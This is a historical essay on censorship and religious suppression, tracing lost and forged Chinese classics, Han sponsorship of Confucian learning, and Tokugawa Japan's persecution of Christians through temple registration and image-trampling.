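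Kong's extra chapters later disappeared. In 317 CE Mei Ze presented the court with a longer *Documents* that supposedly included them, and it became the standard version. In the seventeenth century, Yan Ruoqu and other scholars showed that the additions were forgeries. A forger had been able to pass them off as genuine because the text had gaps, which people attributed to the Qin. By then, educated Chinese had studied a partly invented book as the words of ancient kings for more than 1,300 years.

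### What came out of the tombs

Books buried in tombs before 213 BCE escaped both Li Si's order and the Han editors. The largest collection relevant to the *Documents* belongs to Tsinghua University in Beijing, which acquired about 2,300 slips from Hong Kong in 2008. Tsinghua University's *Ancient Chinese documents challenge understanding of early Confucianism* reports that the slips were carbon-dated to 305 BCE, plus or minus thirty years, and that tomb robbers probably stole them.

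Huang and Cheng (2024), in *Unearthed Bamboo and Silk Documents and the Development of Chinese Humanities*, compare a speech on the slips, "The Announcement of Yin", with the corresponding chapter of Mei Ze's *Documents*. The two share only sentences that other ancient books quote, as one would expect if the forger collected the surviving quotations and made up the rest.

The slips also contain eleven chapters of the same kind that nobody had read for two thousand years. Of the chapters already known, modern scholars accept 28 as genuine. Several of the eleven are missing from the Han list of a hundred titles that scholars long took as a table of contents for the complete work. Meyer (2021), in *Documentation and Argument in Early China*, thinks there was never one original *Documents*, and that different groups kept rewriting a common stock of royal speeches to support their own arguments.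 If he is right, no one can say what percentage of the book was lost, because there was never a fixed, complete version.

Some of the missing material was history. For two thousand years readers learned that the Western Zhou dynasty fell in 771 BCE because King You had amused a concubine by summoning his lords with false alarms, so nobody came when enemies really attacked. In the *Chronicles* on the Tsinghua slips, as Liu summarises them, the king attacked the state sheltering his disinherited son and died in the war. This version, which has no false alarms, may not be more accurate, but historians had not known it existed.

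Other lost works were about who should rule. According to ChinaFile, four recovered texts tell stories of kings who gave up the throne to an able man instead of a son, and at least one recommends this to every ruler. Confucius approves of the practice in one of them, a view no previously known text attributes to him.

The tombs can't show that the First Emperor was responsible for these losses, because their owners died around 300 BCE, almost ninety years before the ban. Huang and Cheng note that many of the recovered works are missing from the catalogue of the Han imperial library, which Liu Xin completed around the end of the first century BCE. The works probably dropped out of use sometime in the three centuries between, and the order of 213 was only one event in that period. Wars also destroyed books. ChinaFile suggests that more works disappeared when editors recopied bamboo books onto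 silk and later paper, in a standardised script, than in the burning. A Han emperor who wanted his son to succeed him also had no more reason than a Qin emperor to pay for copies of an argument against hereditary succession.

Looting makes all of this less certain. Critics worry that dealers sell forgeries and that universities encourage tomb robbery by buying. Huang and Cheng answer that experts and laboratory tests can identify fakes, and that buying is the only responsible way to protect slips once they reach the market. Both work at Tsinghua, which has staked its reputation on its collection. Even if the slips are genuine, as most specialists believe, nobody knows whose tomb they came from or what lay beside them. The case about abdication is safer because one of the texts comes from a tomb at Guodian that archaeologists excavated in 1993.

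### Paying teachers instead of banning rivals

In 136 BCE Emperor Wu of Han set up official posts for erudites in five classics: the *Changes*, the *Documents*, the *Songs*, a text on ritual, and the *Spring and Autumn Annals*. In 124 BCE the court gave these teachers fifty students, who were exempt from labour service and could qualify for government jobs. People could still own, copy and teach other books.

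Ban Gu's history records a proposal to go further, in which Dong Zhongshu, a specialist in the *Annals*, urged the emperor to cut off every teaching outside the classics and the way of Confucius, and never to let the others "advance together" with them. The slogan historians long used to sum up the policy, about dismissing the hundred schools and respecting only Confucian learning, isn't a Han phrase. Chik (2022), in *Imagined Confucian Legacy*, traces it to a 1916 essay in which Yi Baisha attacked Emperor Wu for using Confucius as a figurehead to control the people.

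In terms of the copy formula, the Qin tried to raise *p*, the probability that a copy would perish, while the Han raised *n*, the number of copies, for the books they favoured. Ambitious families paid for copies of the five classics because studying them led to careers. Copies of other works rotted, and fewer people replaced them. Most of the philosophers' works in Liu Xin's catalogue have since disappeared, although the Han never banned them. Wars and palace fires destroyed some, but many were probably lost through neglect alone.

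The catalogue also ranked rival schools lower without condemning them. Chik describes how Liu Xin and his father, Liu Xiang, traced each school to a different office of the ancient Zhou government. In their account, each rival had inherited part of the old learning, while the Confucians had inherited an understanding of all of it, so a reader could respect the other schools and still conclude that he didn't need them.

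Some historians put the two policies in the same category. Machida (1979), in *「文景」から「漢武」へ*, describes the Qin ban and Emperor Wu's measures as two cases of thought control about eighty years apart, by empires that were otherwise much alike. Both governments wanted an approved body of learning run by officials. But a scholar who preferred an unapproved philosopher risked hard labour under the Qin, while under the Han he lost the chance of a salary. Han scholars therefore had much less reason to hide books or join a rebellion.

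Whether sponsorship produced a "victory of Confucianism", as older histories put it, is doubtful. Chik lists five objections by the historian Michael Nylan:

1. It is hard to identify Confucians in the Han as a distinct group with a distinct ideology.
2. We don't know that the empire felt it needed a single orthodoxy.
3. The state's support was inconsistent.
4. Support did not guarantee more uniform thought or practice.
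5. Any uniformity that did result may not have been new.

Her first objection concerns the *ru*, usually translated as "Confucians". Nylan distinguishes three groups whom Han writers called *ru*: people trained in the classics, committed followers of Confucius's ethics, and current or aspiring officials. A man could memorise the *Documents* for his career and ignore its morals. Chik objects that nobody can now sort individuals into these groups, because we can't tell a sincere follower from one who followed for the good prospects. That criticism is fair, but it also means that historians can't show that the salaries changed what people believed.

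Historians who still speak of a victory disagree about when it came. Homer Dubs thought it was gradual and was completed under Emperor Yuan (r. 48–33 BCE). Liang Cai dates the rise of the *ru* to the previous reign, after witchcraft trials had emptied many posts by killing or ruining much of the old elite. Michael Loewe argues that Dong Zhongshu had little influence in his lifetime. Watanabe (2018), in *劉歆の「七略」と儒敎一尊*, thinks that Ban Gu projected his own ideal back onto Emperor Wu's reign, and that a Confucian state began only with a court conference on the classics at the White Tiger Hall in 79 CE. From 136 BCE to 79 CE is more than two centuries, so whatever happened was too slow for people at the time to have noticed a turning point.

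Sponsorship had a clearer effect on the texts. Between 175 and 183 CE the court had seven classics, about 200,000 characters, carved on forty-six stone slabs outside the Imperial Academy in Luoyang so that anyone could check a copy against the official wording. Later dynasties expanded the canon to thirteen books by the Song period, and commentators kept reinterpreting them.

The classics kept their official status, with interruptions, for about two thousand years. The Qing abolished the civil service examinations on them in 1905, and the new Republic removed classics reading from primary schools in 1912.

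## How Japan's rulers outlawed Christianity, 1587 to 1644

The men who reunified Japan after a century of civil war came to see Christianity as a rival power. It had foreign clergy, a port with its own customs revenue, and regional lords with armies. A Han emperor could leave an unapproved philosopher's books alone because nobody commanded soldiers on that philosopher's behalf.

### From Xavier to 300,000 believers

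Francis Xavier, a missionary from the Catholic Jesuit order, brought Christianity to Japan in 1549. Ryrie (2020), in *The Japanese Martyrs*, explains that Xavier first tried to reach the emperor and the shogun, found that neither had real power, and turned to the lords. Many lords wanted Portuguese trade, above all muskets, and some wanted an ally against Buddhist monasteries that had become military powers. In the early 1560s Ōmura Sumitada became the first lord to accept baptism. He burned temples and destroyed statues in his territory, although the Jesuits urged him to stop. In 1580 the Jesuits gained control of the port of Nagasaki, including the right to regulate its trade and keep the customs duties.

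Japan had about 150,000 baptised Christians by the early 1580s, most of them on the southern island of Kyushu, and 32 priests, or one for every 4,700 believers. Alessandro Valignano, whom the Jesuits had sent to inspect the mission, was horrified to find that many people had simply followed their lord into the church. Ryrie thinks those who converted after 1590 were more sincere and came from all levels of society. With so few priests, laypeople ran much of the church's life through brotherhoods that met for prayer and did charitable work.

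The Jesuits estimated that Japan had 300,000 Japanese Christians in the first decade of the seventeenth century, and *The Beginning of Christian Suffering*, a short history from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), puts the peak higher. Missionaries had a motive to overcount, and a baptism doesn't show that someone still believed ten years later.

### Hideyoshi's order and the crucifixions

In 1587 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the general who was completing the conquest of Japan, took control of Kyushu. According to a story Ryrie retells, after an evening of drinking Hideyoshi summoned Takayama Ukon, the Christian commander of his guards, and told him to renounce his religion as a test of loyalty. Ukon refused, and Hideyoshi exiled him. The next day Hideyoshi ordered the missionaries to leave Japan.

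In his 1587 order expelling Christian missionaries, translated by the historian Katja Triplett in *Decree on Banishing Christian Missionaries (1587)*, Hideyoshi called Japan a country of the gods and Christianity an evil law. He complained that lords were forcing commoners to convert and destroying shrines and temples, although they held their lands only temporarily. He gave the missionaries twenty days to leave but told merchants to keep trading. A milder notice from the day before, translated in Oregon State University's *Japan Encounters the West, 1587-1635*, begins by leaving the decision to become a Christian to the individual. According to Tabi Samurai Japan's *Bateren expulsion order (2/2)*, the usual explanation is that Hideyoshi meant the milder notice for his own subjects and the harsher one for the Jesuits.

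The two texts suggest that Hideyoshi worried less about Christian farmers than about baptised lords, who could bring whole provinces into the church and might put its commands above his. He took Nagasaki from the Jesuits in 1588 but did not enforce the expulsion, because he wanted trade with the Portuguese and the Jesuits served as interpreters and go-betweens for it.

The fear of conquest grew in October 1596, when the Spanish galleon *San Felipe* came ashore. Its officers, resentful at being arrested, apparently produced a world map, boasted of Spain's empire and said that missionaries helped to build it. This was believable because Spain already ruled the Philippines. Hideyoshi ordered the execution of all the Franciscans in Japan, a second Catholic order that had arrived from Spanish territory in 1593. His officers arrested about 160 people, but the man in charge managed to spare most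 of them. On 5 February 1597 executioners in Nagasaki crucified 26 people: six European Franciscans, ten Japanese Franciscan brothers, three Japanese Jesuits and seven other Japanese Christians.

Hideyoshi told the Spanish governor in Manila that he had feared for the unity of Japan. Nathalie Kouamé, in *Sûden's Anti-Christian Edict (1614)*, notes that the Portuguese and Jesuits blamed the Spaniards and Franciscans for giving him the idea, who blamed them in return. Much of what we know about the affair therefore comes from people who were quarrelling with each other.

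### The national ban of 1614

Tokugawa Ieyasu, who won power after Hideyoshi's death in 1598, at first tolerated Christianity for the sake of trade. In 1612 his officials uncovered a bribery scandal involving two Christians: Arima Harunobu, a Kyushu lord who wanted to recover lost lands, and Okamoto Daihachi, a retainer of Ieyasu's closest adviser. From prison, Okamoto accused Arima of planning to murder the prefect of Nagasaki. That year the Tokugawa government, known as the shogunate, banned Christianity in the territories it ruled directly.

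Ieyasu had by then passed the title of shogun to his son Hidetada but still made the important decisions. At the end of January 1614 he had the Zen monk Ishin Sūden write a statement on the expulsion of the missionaries. Sūden finished it in one night, and Hidetada signed it. An order issued three days earlier had required officials to gather the missionaries in Nagasaki, destroy the churches and make believers renounce their faith.

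Triplett's *Statement on the Expulsion of the Missionaries (1614)* gives the text in English. Sūden wrote that the Christians had come to spread a heretical law and disrupt true religion, and so "overturn the government of our country and take it over". Citing Buddhist scripture and quoting Confucius, he argued that Japan was the land of both the *kami*, its native gods, and the Buddhas, and that the two were the same beings under different names. Kouamé thinks that Sūden gave the new state its orthodoxy by describing Japan's own religion in this way. The historian Takagi Shōsaku found that Sūden's account of how Buddhism reached Japan follows a fifteenth-century monk's preface to a work on diplomacy, even in its quotations.

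The only Christian practice Sūden described was hurrying to executions and bowing to the condemned. Kouamé connects this to an execution in Kyoto a few months earlier, where Christians in the crowd had knelt before the body of a Christian criminal. Sūden did not argue against the immortality of the soul, the resurrection or any other Christian doctrine.

It is unclear why Ieyasu acted when he did. Only three months earlier, he had allowed an embassy to leave for Europe whose aims included obtaining a Franciscan bishop for northeastern Japan. Kouamé attributes the timing to Ieyasu's preparations for war against Hideyoshi's son in Osaka. He needed lead for bullets and European cannon. The English had just opened a trading post in Japan, the Dutch already had one, and both were Protestant rivals of Spain and Portugal. By banning the Catholics, Ieyasu could win the favour of his new suppliers.

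Triplett accepts this argument, which explains the timing and the mildness of the first years well. But it rests mostly on the sequence of events, and the persecution grew worse after Osaka fell in 1615, even though the need for foreign guns was then less urgent. Kouamé replies that there was no overall plan and that each measure made the next one easier. If she is right, the ban began largely as a diplomatic gesture, though it lasted 259 years.

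In November 1614 about a hundred priests and brothers sailed for Macao or Manila, and Takayama Ukon went into exile with other Christian notables. At least 33 priests stayed illegally. Some senior officials ignored priests who posed as merchants. Missionary reports list 282 Japanese Christians killed between 1614 and 1620, a small number for a community of that size.

Lords had their own reasons to be lenient. *Neither Apostates nor Martyrs* (Nogueira Ramos 2021) studies Shimabara, a peninsula in Kyushu with some 20,000 Catholics. Its lord from 1616, Matsukura Shigemasa, was building a castle town and needed steady revenue. A Jesuit wrote in 1621 that Shigemasa left the Catholics in peace because they paid their taxes without complaint. Peasants in this period often ran away to other domains, so persecution could have driven away taxpayers. In 1623 six Jesuits, including the head of the order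 in Japan, were living on his land.

### From martyrs to renunciations

Hidetada became harsher after officials caught a Japanese trader smuggling in two European priests. On 10 September 1622 executioners in Nagasaki burned 25 Christians and beheaded 30. They used fire partly so that nobody could collect relics. In December 1623 the next shogun, Iemitsu, had 89 people killed in his capital, Edo (now Tokyo). Fourteen of them were non-Christians accused of helping Christians. Jesuits still recorded new converts between 1624 and 1626.

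Public executions were poorly suited to suppressing Christianity, because Catholics believed that martyrs went to heaven. Missionaries gave believers texts on how to prepare for such a death. When a Kyushu lord executed eight Christian families in 1613, a reported 20,000 Christians watched in silent ranks. Sūden had complained that Christians bowed to condemned people, and the executions added to their number.

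The persecution became general in 1627, and officials concentrated on making people renounce the faith. In Shimabara the change had begun in December 1625, when the presence of three Jesuits became too well known for Shigemasa to pretend ignorance. His officers had village headmen and elders list the Christians, then put pressure mainly on the headmen, the elders and Shigemasa's retainers, expecting everyone else to follow. Torturers took prisoners up to the hot springs on Mount Unzen. Many Christians had gone to their deaths without complaint, even gratefully, so, according to Schoolgirl Milky Crisis' *The Mouths of Hell* (2016), the torturers dipped them in and out of the scalding water to prolong the suffering. Elsewhere officials hung people upside down over a pit until they gave in or died.

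A headman who renounced Christianity left no relics, went on paying taxes and showed his neighbours that they could renounce it too. Priests who gave in were even more useful to the authorities. Cristóvão Ferreira, the deputy head of the Jesuits in Japan, had written long reports to Rome about the courage of the martyrs. In 1633 he recanted after six hours over the pit, the first priest to do so by Ryrie's account, and became an informer. Patheos' *Denying the Faith* describes his later work as an interrogator of captured Christians and the tract he wrote against the religion. Any priest who faced the pit after him knew that he could sign a recantation and live in Nagasaki.

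Ryrie counts about 1,200 Christians executed or tortured to death between 1627 and 1634. MLIT's *Despite Forced Conversion to Buddhism, Many Hidden Christians Maintain Their Faith* reports that 75 missionaries and more than 1,000 Japanese Catholics were executed between 1617 and 1644. By either count, less than one percent of the 300,000 Christians were killed. Most of the others renounced the faith, hid or avoided inspection.

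Many Christians who renounced their faith did so insincerely, but they still took the act seriously. A Jesuit booklet from about 1620 allowed believers to flee, to hide their religious objects and to say nothing of their faith unless someone asked, but it forbade them to act as Buddhists. Ferreira reported that when officers in Shimabara ordered Christians to venerate the Buddha in front of monks, a minority did so and most stood silent, believing that even a pretence gravely offended God. A Catholic who sins in this way can confess to a priest and receive forgiveness, so the priests still in hiding spent much of their time travelling to "pick up" the fallen, as they put it, and each priest's arrest left more people with no one to forgive them.

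### The Shimabara rising

In late 1637 peasants in southern Shimabara and the nearby Amakusa islands rebelled. Most were former Christians who had formally given up the religion. Masterless samurai and village headmen led them, in the name of a charismatic youth called Amakusa Shirō. After early victories they fortified themselves in the disused Hara Castle, where the shogunate besieged them with about 120,000 men and a Dutch ship's guns. The castle fell in April 1638.

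MLIT's *The Edict Banning Christianity and the Shimabara Rebellion* attributes the rebellion to famine and the cruelty of the local lord, Shigemasa's son. Older Japanese histories also mostly gave economic causes, but since the 1980s many historians have stressed religion. The rebels gave both reasons in letters, which the two armies shot to each other on arrows during the siege. Ōhashi (2025) compares the rebels' replies in *島原天草一揆と近世秩序(1)*, a set of university lecture notes on the rebellion. In one, the rebels wrote that they would have no complaint if the government left their religion alone. In another, they complained of heavy levies they could not pay.

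Nogueira Ramos argues that remorse over having renounced Christianity was one of the main triggers of the rebellion. In a letter of February 1638 the rebels explained that they had changed their religion several times out of weakness, weeping "tears of blood", and feared that they would do it again. A captured rebel commander testified that villages had sent messengers to Shirō to say that they regretted their apostasy. Shirō's followers treated him as something like a priest.

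Ōhashi thinks it is a mistake to sort the rebels by a single trait, since a peasant could be both an overtaxed farmer and a Christian. Some rebels were neither willing nor Christian. On one island, 73 Buddhists fled after rebels threatened to kill anyone who refused to convert. Hunger and taxes probably explain much of the anger, and the church helps explain how so many people acted together. The villages with brotherhoods, which had met once or twice a month, were central to the rising. Brotherhood members had some idea who around them still believed, unlike the isolated dissenters in Kuran's model.

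The number of dead is uncertain. EBSCO's *Shimabara Revolt* repeats the traditional account that the shogun's army massacred all 37,000 participants, including women and children. That can't be quite right, because testimony from deserters who left the castle survives. MLIT puts the rebels in the castle at more than 20,000, and New World Encyclopedia's *Shimabara Rebellion* gives 27,000 to 37,000 rebels and over 27,000 dead. Even the lowest figure is many times the number of Christians executed in the previous 24 years, although not all of the rebels were Christians.

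According to Ōhashi (2025), in *島原天草一揆と近世秩序(2)*, the shogun's commander invited non-Christians to surrender so that he could blame the Shimabara-Amakusa rising on Christianity alone. The rebel leaders refused to let them leave, and his army killed the whole group, treating them all as Christians. The shogunate later shifted the blame to misrule by the two local lords, which was easier to defend than killing people whose only fault was being inside the castle.

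The shogunate still treated the rising as a Christian plot with possible foreign support, although no foreign help had come. In 1639 it banned Portuguese ships. When a Portuguese embassy arrived the next year with no missionaries aboard, officials burned the ship and executed almost everyone on it. The Dutch could stay, but in 1641 they had to move to Dejima, a small man-made island at Nagasaki. The rising had also shown that people who had renounced Christianity could return to it. Inoue Masashige, whom the shogunate put in charge of the campaign against Christianity in 1638, pressed the lords to inspect their subjects' religion regularly, and these inspections in time became a yearly duty.

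### The last priests

About 30 Jesuits worked in Japan between 1615 and 1622. By 1633 there were 17, and officials caught 11 that year. Ten missionaries who slipped into the country were captives by the end of 1643. In 1644 officials killed Konishi Mansho, a Japanese priest and supposedly the last one in the country.

In Catholic teaching, only a priest can say Mass, forgive sins in confession and anoint the dying, and only a bishop can ordain a priest. A community that loses its clergy therefore can't replace them without outside help, and the shogunate had closed the ports through which help might have come. The community also loses the people who correct its prayers and explain its books. It can still admit new members, because any layperson may baptise when no priest is available.

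By 1644 the shogunate had ended public Christian worship, removed every Christian lord and cut the believers off from Rome, but it had not found all the believers or fully stopped villagers from passing on the faith. Japanese Christians had never had enough priests, so they already had lay leaders and a booklet on contrition for people who could not confess. The booklet, which the Jesuits had printed in 1603, taught that anyone who sincerely regretted a sin and promised to confess it as soon as possible would be forgiven. After 1644 nobody could keep that promise, but villagers went on copying the booklet in secret.

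## Temple registration and image-trampling in Tokugawa Japan

After the Shimabara rising, the shogunate could no longer trust renunciations of Christianity, because many of the rebels had formally renounced it years before. Once the last priests were gone, it also could not find believers by following them. It therefore came to require everyone in Japan to prove that they were not Christian. Under this system, called temple registration (*terauke*), people needed a certificate, usually renewed every year, in which a Buddhist temple declared them its parishioners. In Nagasaki and some other places, people also had to step on an image of Christ or the Virgin Mary, a test known as image-trampling.

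### The certificate and the register

The 1678 register for Senzushima, a village of 367 people southwest of Edo, includes a 32-year-old man named Riemon. It then lists his wife, aged 31, whose name the compiler left out, their six-year-old daughter, Katsu, and Riemon's 60-year-old father, Chōzaemon. For each person, it gives a Buddhist sect, a home, a birthplace and a statement that the family temple was Zenpukuji, in another village. Tamamuro (2001) reproduces the entry in *Local Society and the Temple-Parishioner Relationship within the Bakufu's Governance Structure* (*bakufu* is the Japanese word for the shogunate).

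Every year a family's priest had to vouch for each member, for a fee. Tamamuro (2009), in *The Development of the Temple-Parishioner System*, puts the average at ten to twenty *mon* (small copper coins) per person, so a household of four owed 40 to 80. Village officials gathered the certificates and compiled the register, which carried the temple's seal. On the shogun's own lands, they submitted it to the local intendant in autumn, when he estimated the harvest or collected the tax. He kept the register and sent Edo a single page of totals. In the lords' domains, a magistrate of temples and shrines supervised the work.

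The villagers of Senzushima (which another translator reads as Chitsushima) had made promises at the front of an earlier register, from 1665. They declared that nobody in the village was a Christian or looked like one. If anyone accused a villager, the priest and the headman would go anywhere to defend him. Whoever married, moved or was adopted would get a new certificate. Villagers would report any relative who had renounced Christianity, however long ago. A family that wanted to hold a funeral at home, without the temple, would tell the authorities first to avoid suspicion.

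If a priest refused to certify a household, it went "off the log", and officials entered its members in a separate register for *hinin* ("nonpersons"), a group at the bottom of society. They could regain their old status within ten years, but only if the same priest certified them again.

In 1846 a peasant named Sajirō wrote to his temple to ask for this. He confessed that he had skipped his parents' memorial services, paid none of his dues since 1844, been rude when the priest called, and given nothing towards repairing the main hall. He promised to arrange matters as the temple wished from then on. Tamamuro concludes that temples held something close to a power of life and death over their parishioners. One letter of apology is limited evidence for that, and Sajirō had evidently held out for a couple of years before giving in. But the priest was using an anti-Christian law to collect a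 debt from a man whom nobody seems to have suspected of being a Christian.

### From former Christians to everyone

The first people who needed certificates were Christians who had just renounced their faith. In early 1614 the lord of Kokura, in northern Kyushu, had his officials round up 2,047 Christians and make them convert. Each had to supply four documents: a personal vow, a guarantee from fellow villagers, another from village officials, and a statement from a Buddhist priest that the convert now belonged to his temple. One temple took on 656 of them. These are the oldest surviving certificates that Tamamuro knows of.

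Registers came next. MLIT dates the first, in Nagasaki, to 1616, though the oldest surviving one is from 1634. In 1638 the shogunate ordered certificates for every person in Japan, which, according to Tamamuro, turned a measure against converts into a general rule.

Practice lagged behind the order. The few surviving registers from 1638 to 1640 come from Kyoto, Kyushu and other places where Christians had been numerous, and practically none survive from other areas before the second half of the century. Nogueira Ramos summarises the historian Ōhashi Yukihiro's comparison of 44 territories. In the 1620s and 1630s only a few territories inspected religion, irregularly and mostly using officers. In the 1640s and 1650s a majority did so, using Buddhist clergy. Inspection became universal in the 1660s, after officials had found hidden communities in three separate regions. The shogunate's laws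 expanded over the same period. In 1660 it made parish temples legally responsible for checking peasants and townspeople, in 1664 it told every domain to appoint a magistrate for the purpose, and in 1671 it standardised the register. The system took about half a century to spread from Kokura to the whole country.

Even then, domains differed in how strictly they enforced the rules. Inoue Masashige, who ran the shogunate's campaign, complained that some lords made their subjects join a temple and sign an oath, then let inspections lapse for a year or two. Ōmura, near Nagasaki, became stricter after mass arrests there in 1657 and 1658. It required families to show every corpse to the Buddhist clergy before cremation, and it expected villagers to clean the local shrine and join in its festivals.

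Okayama, Mito and Aizu departed furthest from the rule by allowing Shinto certification in place of temple certification. *Shinto Certification and Religious Differentiation* notes that earlier scholars had treated this as part of an anti-Buddhist policy in the three domains. The lords of Okayama and Mito were hostile to the temples and, by Tamamuro's account, destroyed nearly sixty percent of those in their territories. But if a Shinto priest could certify people in place of a Buddhist one, the purpose of the certificate was to rule out Christianity, and which lawful religion people followed instead mattered much less.

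### Informers, inspectors and watched families

In October 1638 the shogunate put up notice boards across the country offering silver for information about Christians. Exposing a priest earned 200 coins, a missionary brother 100, and an ordinary Christian 30 or 50. Tamamuro calculates that 200 coins would have bought rice for a family of four for twenty years. Former Christians could also claim the money, and the shogunate promised to drop all charges against them.

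No surviving document shows that anyone collected such a sum, and Tamamuro suspects that the reward may have been a ploy. He still believes that many people informed because of it, although he gives no count. The offer could have worked even if nobody was ever paid, because Christians who read the board had to wonder whether their friends would inform on them.

In 1640 Inoue formally became investigator of religion, with an income that raised him to the rank of lord. Six years later the shogunate built a prison in Edo for suspected Christians. Inoue stayed in the post until 1658, and his successor compiled his notes on how Christians behaved and how to catch them. He had learned, for instance, that they hid holy pictures in the hilts of their short swords, and the ashes of priests burned at the stake inside pillows and incense boxes.

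The households in each group of five answered for one another's conduct, but Nosco points out that Christians in the towns could form groups entirely of Christians, which undermined the system.

From 1687 the shogunate required separate lists of people who had renounced Christianity and of their relatives and descendants. It kept them under watch for several generations, following descent through sons for longer than through daughters. Domains such as Usuki, in eastern Kyushu, recorded these people at set points in their lives. Someone whose great-grandfather had trampled on a crucifix in the 1630s might therefore still have a file, whatever he himself believed, and families that had never been Christian had a reason to hesitate before marrying into his.

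### Image-trampling

Officials in Nagasaki began the test between 1626 and 1629. Haiku Topics' *Stepping on a Christian image* (2006), a page on a poetry blog, gives both years as possibilities, while *Fumi-e*, a catalogue entry from Singapore's national collection, gives 1629. The Japanese call the image a *fumi-e* and the act *ebumi*. At first inspectors used whatever they had, such as crosses and religious pictures, and they set some confiscated images in wooden frames to protect them from wear. In 1669, according to MLIT, the Nagasaki magistrate had a bronze founder, Hagiwara Yūsa, cast twenty brass reliefs for the test.

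Surviving plates usually show the Virgin Mary or scenes from the death of Christ. The one in Singapore, dated 1670, measures 17.8 by 13.3 centimetres, shorter than an adult's foot.

The image-trampling session took place in Nagasaki at the start of each year. BBC's *The Japanese Christians forced to trample on Christ* describes how every resident had to step on the plate, including samurai and Buddhist monks, and how officials carried it to the homes of people too ill to come. Officials then stamped each person's name in the register. Nogueira Ramos told the BBC that the method was well thought out, because Japanese Christians at the time relied heavily on images when they prayed.

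Inspectors watched people's expressions as well as whether they stepped on the image. Inoue wrote that women, especially old women, turned red when told to step, threw off their headdresses, breathed heavily and sweated. He added that some of them venerated the same images in private. According to *Kami Fumi-e* (Montanari, Colomban and colleagues, 2025), the authorities used torture when someone refused or hesitated. None of Inoue's signs is reliable, because an innocent woman who knew what happened to suspects would have sweated too.

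How far image-trampling spread is uncertain. Montanari and colleagues write that sessions took place every year throughout Japan from 1688, but this seems unlikely given the number of plates. Twenty brass plates, each visiting one village a day, would have reached about 7,300 villages in a year, and Tamamuro counts nearly 65,000. According to Haiku Topics, the Nagasaki plates went to the lords of neighbouring domains for examining suspects, which is more plausible, although some domains further away may have had their own images that have since disappeared. Most Japanese probably needed only a temple certificate and never had to trample an image.

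Demand from collectors has made the evidence less reliable. Museums in London, Boston and elsewhere own paper prints of a priest's head above a cross, supposedly made for people to trample on. Montanari and colleagues analysed four similar prints from a private collection. The most common type contains a synthetic red pigment and chromium, which Japanese papermakers did not use widely until the twentieth century. The researchers conclude that this type was made between about 1900 and the 1950s for buyers of Christian relics, including American servicemen.

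The magistrate of Nagasaki ended image-trampling in 1858, the year Japan signed treaties with five Western powers. By then the practice was more than two centuries old and had become part of the local calendar. Poets still use the word *ebumi* (image-trampling) to signal early spring.

### Fees, funerals and blame

The shogunate needed tens of thousands of priests to run temple registration, and it gave them strong reasons to cooperate. Many commoners had never belonged to a temple, and many villages had none. Buddhist sects met the demand by turning roadside chapels and village halls into temples and installing a priest in each. Tamamuro estimates that nearly seventy percent of the temples that exist today began in this rush. Most were poor. Around 1640, according to Nogueira Ramos, citing the historian Nam-lin Hur, four in five temples could not support themselves from their land alone,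 so they needed money from parishioners.

Temples earned little from the certificate itself and far more from funerals. A priest gave each dead person a Buddhist name, and in one sect around Edo in 1831 the cheapest name cost 1,000 *mon*, as much as fifty to a hundred certificates. Grander names cost several gold coins. By 1700 temples also expected a gravestone and fifteen memorial services for each of the dead, the last in the thirty-third year. A family that objected still needed the priest to sign its certificate.

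Temples used a forged law to increase their power over parishioners. Copies began to circulate around 1735 of a law on parishioners' duties, supposedly issued by Tokugawa Ieyasu in 1613. It allowed a temple to strike off anyone who missed the services for his ancestors, and to treat those who would not pay for temple projects as heretics. It also let priests decide from the look of a corpse whether the dead person had belonged to a forbidden religion. The forger made the mistake of mentioning two Buddhist groups that the shogunate did not ban until 1669 and 1691. Temples still copied the document widely and used it to justify refusing certificates. Legal historians in the later nineteenth century still believed it was genuine.

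These incentives made priests thorough about attendance and fees, but not good at finding Christians. If a man turned out to be a Christian after a priest had certified him for twenty years, the priest had sealed twenty false statements and had to defend himself before the authorities. The headman who had compiled the register was in the same position. Li Si's order had made silence dangerous for Qin officials from the start, whereas a Japanese guarantor signed before he learned the truth, if he ever did, and by then a discovery exposed his own negligence.

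Lords had similar reasons to leave hidden Christian communities alone. *Anti-Kirishitan Surveillance in Early Modern Japan* attributes their tolerance to the economic cost of disturbing these communities, the declining threat that Christianity posed, and the believers' growing skill at concealment. In 1660, for example, only two years after Ōmura had arrested more than 500 hidden Christians, its officers inspected 21 villages on the nearby coast. Relying on the local monk, they reported that the inhabitants of Mie truly believed in the gods and Buddhas, went to temple without laziness and kept their shrines extremely clean. They described the other villages in almost the same sentences, and Nogueira Ramos notes that they wrote in much more detail about the harvest. Two centuries later, when it was safe, many people in Mie joined the Catholic Church.

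### Buddhist heretics and the population count

The temple registration system, built to exclude Christianity, could easily be used against other religious groups. The Fuju-fuse, a branch of Nichiren Buddhism, held that believers should neither accept gifts from people who did not believe in the Lotus Sutra nor give to them. They therefore refused the shogunate's gifts of land to temples, which brought them into conflict with it. The shogunate banned the group in 1669, and in 1691 it banned the Hiden, an offshoot that had tried to compromise. It needed no new police force, because a temple that could not issue certificates could not keep a lawful parish. Followers had to register elsewhere, and some practised in secret, much as Christians did. The government did not recognise the Fuju-fuse again until 1876.

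The sect's name also became a useful insult. Under the forged law, anyone who did not do his share of the temple's business counted as a believer in the Fuju-fuse. This put parishioners who were merely stingy in the same group as devout sectarians who refused to give money.

Regional lords added their own bans. From the sixteenth century until the Meiji era, Satsuma and Hitoyoshi, in southern Kyushu, prohibited Shin Buddhism, one of the largest Buddhist schools elsewhere in Japan. Believers there also hid their religious objects and practised in secret.

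Meanwhile the registers became more like a census. In 1671 the shogunate told its intendants to list every peasant household, count men and women separately for each village, district and province, and record deaths, newcomers and everyone who left to marry or work. It added that they should look into many things, not only religion. The Senzushima books show the change. The 1665 inquiry covered servants and people over fifteen, which fits a search for Christians. The 1678 register includes Katsu, a six-year-old girl who was an unlikely suspect but would one day be a taxpayer's wife. Officials kept compiling the registers until 1870, and demographers now use them to study marriage, family size and migration.

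This second use, keeping track of where peasants were, helps explain why the system outlasted the threat. Nosco dates the last executions of Christians to 1697, but the government went on asking people to prove that they were not Christians for another 173 years.

### What the tests measured

In 1645 officers in Hasami, a village in the Ōmura domain, questioned a woman about some Christian objects. She told them that she had joined a Zen temple while living in Nagasaki. After she came home, the inspections were so harsh that she trod on a Christian object and joined a Shingon temple. "However my heart was still Christian," she said. She owned a wooden statue and many other Christian things, and had shown the statue to one other woman in the village. By then she had passed every test the authorities had, including two temple memberships, but her possessions incriminated her.

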